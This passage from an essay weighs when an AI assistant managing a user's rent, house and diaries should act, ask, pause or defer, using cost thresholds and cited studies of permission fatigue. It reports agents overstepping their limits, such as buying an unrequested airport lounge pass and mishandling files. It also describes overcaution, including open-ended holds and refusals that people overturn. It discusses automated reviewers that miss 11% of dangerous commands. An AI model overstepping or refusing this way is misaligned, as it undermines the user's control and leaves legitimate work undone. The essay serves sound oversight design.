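Each cost measures how much worse the mistake is than the right choice. On average, acting costs (1 − p)W and not acting costs pM. Acting is therefore better when (1 − p)W < pM, which rearranges to

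p > W / (W + M)

According to *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), software that sorts cases into classes should choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. The costs below are assumptions.

| Decision | W | M | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the rent when a missed payment could lead to eviction | $900 | $5,000 | 15% |
| Pay the rent when the brother can cover the month himself | $900 | $50 | 95% |
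| Keep refusing to sell the house | $5,000 | $100,000 | 5% |
| Delete the diaries when waiting a month does little harm | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| Delete the diaries when relatives are trying to read them | 100 | 20 | 83% |

Following a prohibition means refusing, so for the house, W is the harm from losing a willing buyer and M is the harm from a sale Maria had forbidden. The assistant should keep refusing as long as the chance that her ban still stands is above about 5%. The diary figures have no units because only their ratio matters.

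The assistant doesn't need an exact value for the diary, and nobody could give one. If wrongful deletion counted 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would rise only from 99.0% to 99.9%. Three missed check-ins, which made Maria's death about 14% likely in the example with long absences, would fall far short of both. The rent threshold, however, moves from 15% to 95% depending on whether the brother can pay for a month, so finding that out is more useful than refining p.

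The probability has to account for every remaining doubt. Suppose a government record leaves a 0.4% chance that Maria is alive, and there is a 2% chance that she withdrew the diary instruction in a message nobody kept. Then p is 0.996 × 0.98, or about 97.6%, which is below 99%. The assistant should look for the missing message, since waiting another month would do little harm.

Maria should decide how bad each mistake would be, if she can, because that is a judgement about her life. She doesn't have to use numbers. She could say "if in doubt, pay" or "if in doubt, keep the diaries", and the assistant would know which mistake she minds more.

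### When asking is better than guessing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) used a threshold of this kind for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could open the calendar to schedule a meeting. Horvitz then added the option of asking the user. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but less convenient than a wanted one, so asking is best when the probability that the user wants the action is neither high nor low. This replaces the single threshold with two, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting. LookOut's users could set both directly.

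Suppose a question takes $5 worth of Maria's time, and she answers correctly before the rent is due. With the eviction costs in the table, paying without asking is cheapest only if p is above 99.4%, and doing nothing is cheapest only if p is below 0.1%. The assistant should ask if p is anywhere in between. The 15% threshold therefore matters only when nobody can reach her in time.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to agents that can choose among many questions. For each possible answer to a question, the agent estimates how good its best decision would be, then averages these estimates. It asks only if the average exceeds the estimated value of its best decision now by more than the penalty for asking. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

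A question is useless if every likely answer leads to the same action. For example, it doesn't help to ask a possibly hijacked account to confirm its own request.

An agent can also look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how many failed searches an agent should accept before it asks a person. In its example, the agent asks at once when the penalty for asking is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches when it is 8, and after six when it is 60. The assistant should likewise read the log and the bank statement before asking Maria whether the brother has already paid.

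### The middle options and how they fail

| Option | Good for | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Maria | Almost any doubt while she can decide | She can't answer in time, or someone else controls the channel |
| Ask a person she named | Facts, such as whether she is in hospital | That person stands to gain, or is guessing at her wishes |
| Take a reversible step | Archiving the diaries instead of deleting them | The step proves hard to undo |
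| Hold the money or data | A suspicious request for a large transfer | The delay itself does the damage |
| Hand over to the personal representative | Decisions after her death | No court has appointed one yet |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause when an approval request goes unanswered, and that the request make this clear. That is a good default for a new action, but pausing the rent can do more harm than continuing to pay it. If Maria doesn't answer, the assistant should therefore follow the entry on silence in her record, which allows two more payments before a pause.

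Whether to ask her sister depends on the question. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers an AI model that can pass its task to a more reliable one. When the model is about to finish, it should pass the task on if

b < q − γ/L

where b is its own chance of being right, q is the other's, γ is the cost of asking and L is the cost of an error. Suppose phoning the sister costs 1% as much as an error. Relatives guess a patient's wishes correctly about 68% of the time, so if the sister does no better, the assistant should defer to her about Maria's wishes only when its own confidence is below 67%. If she is right 95% of the time about whether Maria is alive, the limit rises to 94%. A second person is much more useful for checking facts than for guessing wishes.

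InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* cites a 2024 survey in which only 42% of investors had named a trusted contact for their accounts. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, doesn't let someone make transactions merely because a customer named them as a trusted contact. Maria's assistant should likewise let a named person confirm facts or request a pause, but never order a sale.

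FINRA also lets a brokerage firm delay a payment or trade if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The employee who handles the account can't impose the hold alone. The firm must start a review immediately and explain the hold to the customer and the trusted contact within two business days. The hold ends after 15 business days, or 25 if the review supports the suspicion, or 55 if the firm has also reported the case to a state authority or court. FINRA added the longest period partly because investigations by adult protective services took 52.6 days on average. In 2026 FINRA proposed raising the maximum to 145.

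In one case, a hold stopped a brother-in-law from taking $50,000, which is a reason to notify more than one person. The procedure would suit a request to sell Maria's house, because a genuine seller can usually wait a few weeks. It would work badly for the rent, because a hold of 55 business days lasts about eleven weeks and would delay two or three payments.

Every hold needs an end date, or it becomes a refusal that nobody decided on. If wrongly deleting the diaries does 100 units of harm and keeping them does 1 unit a month, a 100-month hold does as much harm as the wrongful deletion.

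It isn't always obvious whether a step is reversible. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend that permission requests make clear whether the user can undo the action. The assistant can restore an archived diary exactly, but if it withdraws an advertisement for the house, the neighbours will already have seen it.

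### How often to ask again

A permission can become outdated while its token remains valid. Surapani and colleagues call this authorization decay. It happens, for example, when a task is finished, the user's instructions change or the object becomes more sensitive. Ding and colleagues found almost no mechanisms for letting permissions lapse with age.

The simplest reason to ask again is that the facts have changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives every stored permission a number that identifies the state of authority behind it. Whenever that authority changes, however little time has passed, the current number goes up and the software rejects any permission with an old number. The agent may apply for a new permission under the current rules.

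Changes in the agent can also affect whether an old permission still applies. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) distinguishes changes that cancel the permission from those that only alter which permission the agent needs. It also includes a limit, set by the user, that no change in the agent can raise, so years of reliable payments would not entitle the assistant to exceed Maria's limit.

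The assistant won't hear about every change, so it also needs a calendar. Suppose each month there is a probability h that Maria stops wanting the payments and nothing alerts the assistant. With a review every n months, about n/2 wrong payments follow each such change. If a wrong payment costs W and a review costs c, the average monthly cost is hWn/2 + c/n, which is lowest when

n = √(2c / hW)

If h is 0.05%, W is $900 and a careful review takes $30 worth of Maria's time, n is about 11.5 months, so a yearly review is about right. If unnoticed changes were ten times as likely, the interval would be three or four months. For a $9 subscription with h still at 0.05%, it would be nearly ten years.

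This treats c as constant, but each extra question can make Maria read the next one less carefully. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tests a budget for how often an agent may interrupt, and treats demanding or unjustified questions as more burdensome. Maria's assistant could have a budget for routine questions that exempts questions about anything irreversible, so that early trivial questions can't stop it from asking about the house.

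### What happens when people get too many requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's programming agent, reports the largest experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was just a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people, but the decline is consistent with fatigue.

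An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making that reviewer the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that the reviewer still let 11% through.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Most individual commands are probably harmless, which explains part of the gap. People may also read more carefully when they care about the subject, which is another reason to prefer Maria's yearly review to monthly approvals.

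When agents often ask for permission, many users switch the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't explain what the command would do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to constant requests, an automated reviewer that users can barely control.

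Fatigue doesn't explain everything, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 60% of the seven. Those who first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action blocked only 40%, even though they saw fewer requests.

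They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The strictest people had chosen "never" and so got no requests, which may partly explain the high approval rate, but not the weaker protection overall. An "ask me first" rule protects Maria only if she is willing to say no when asked. If she is sure about the house, a "never" rule is safer.

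Systems can reduce permission requests without giving the agent more freedom. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that confining Claude Code to a closed-off workspace, where it could act without asking, cut requests by 84%. A bank rule that allows one rent payment a month to one landlord would have a similar effect. The review warns that "always allow" buttons also reduce requests, but by silently widening what the user trusts.

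The remaining requests should give the person enough information to decide. Surapani and colleagues want them to show the exact action, what prompted it and the alternatives. If the landlord asks for $1,150, the assistant could tell Maria that the request came by email and that her limit is $1,000, then let her pay the old amount, pay the new amount once, raise the limit or stop. Salerno and colleagues add that systems should distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. If Maria says "not this month", the assistant shouldn't end the rent instruction, and if she approves several payments in a row, it shouldn't treat that as a lasting preference.

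### Signs that a system is getting this wrong

| Where to look | It acts too readily | It stops or asks too readily |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Payments continue long after Maria missed a review | She gets one every month and approves it within seconds |
| Permissions | The list grows and never shrinks | Permissions lapse while people still depend on them |
| Reports of death | One email is enough to delete the diaries | One anonymous email is enough to stop the rent |
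| Holds | Large transfers leave before anyone can object | Holds have no end date |
| Past decisions | It hasn't questioned anything for years | People overturn most of its refusals |
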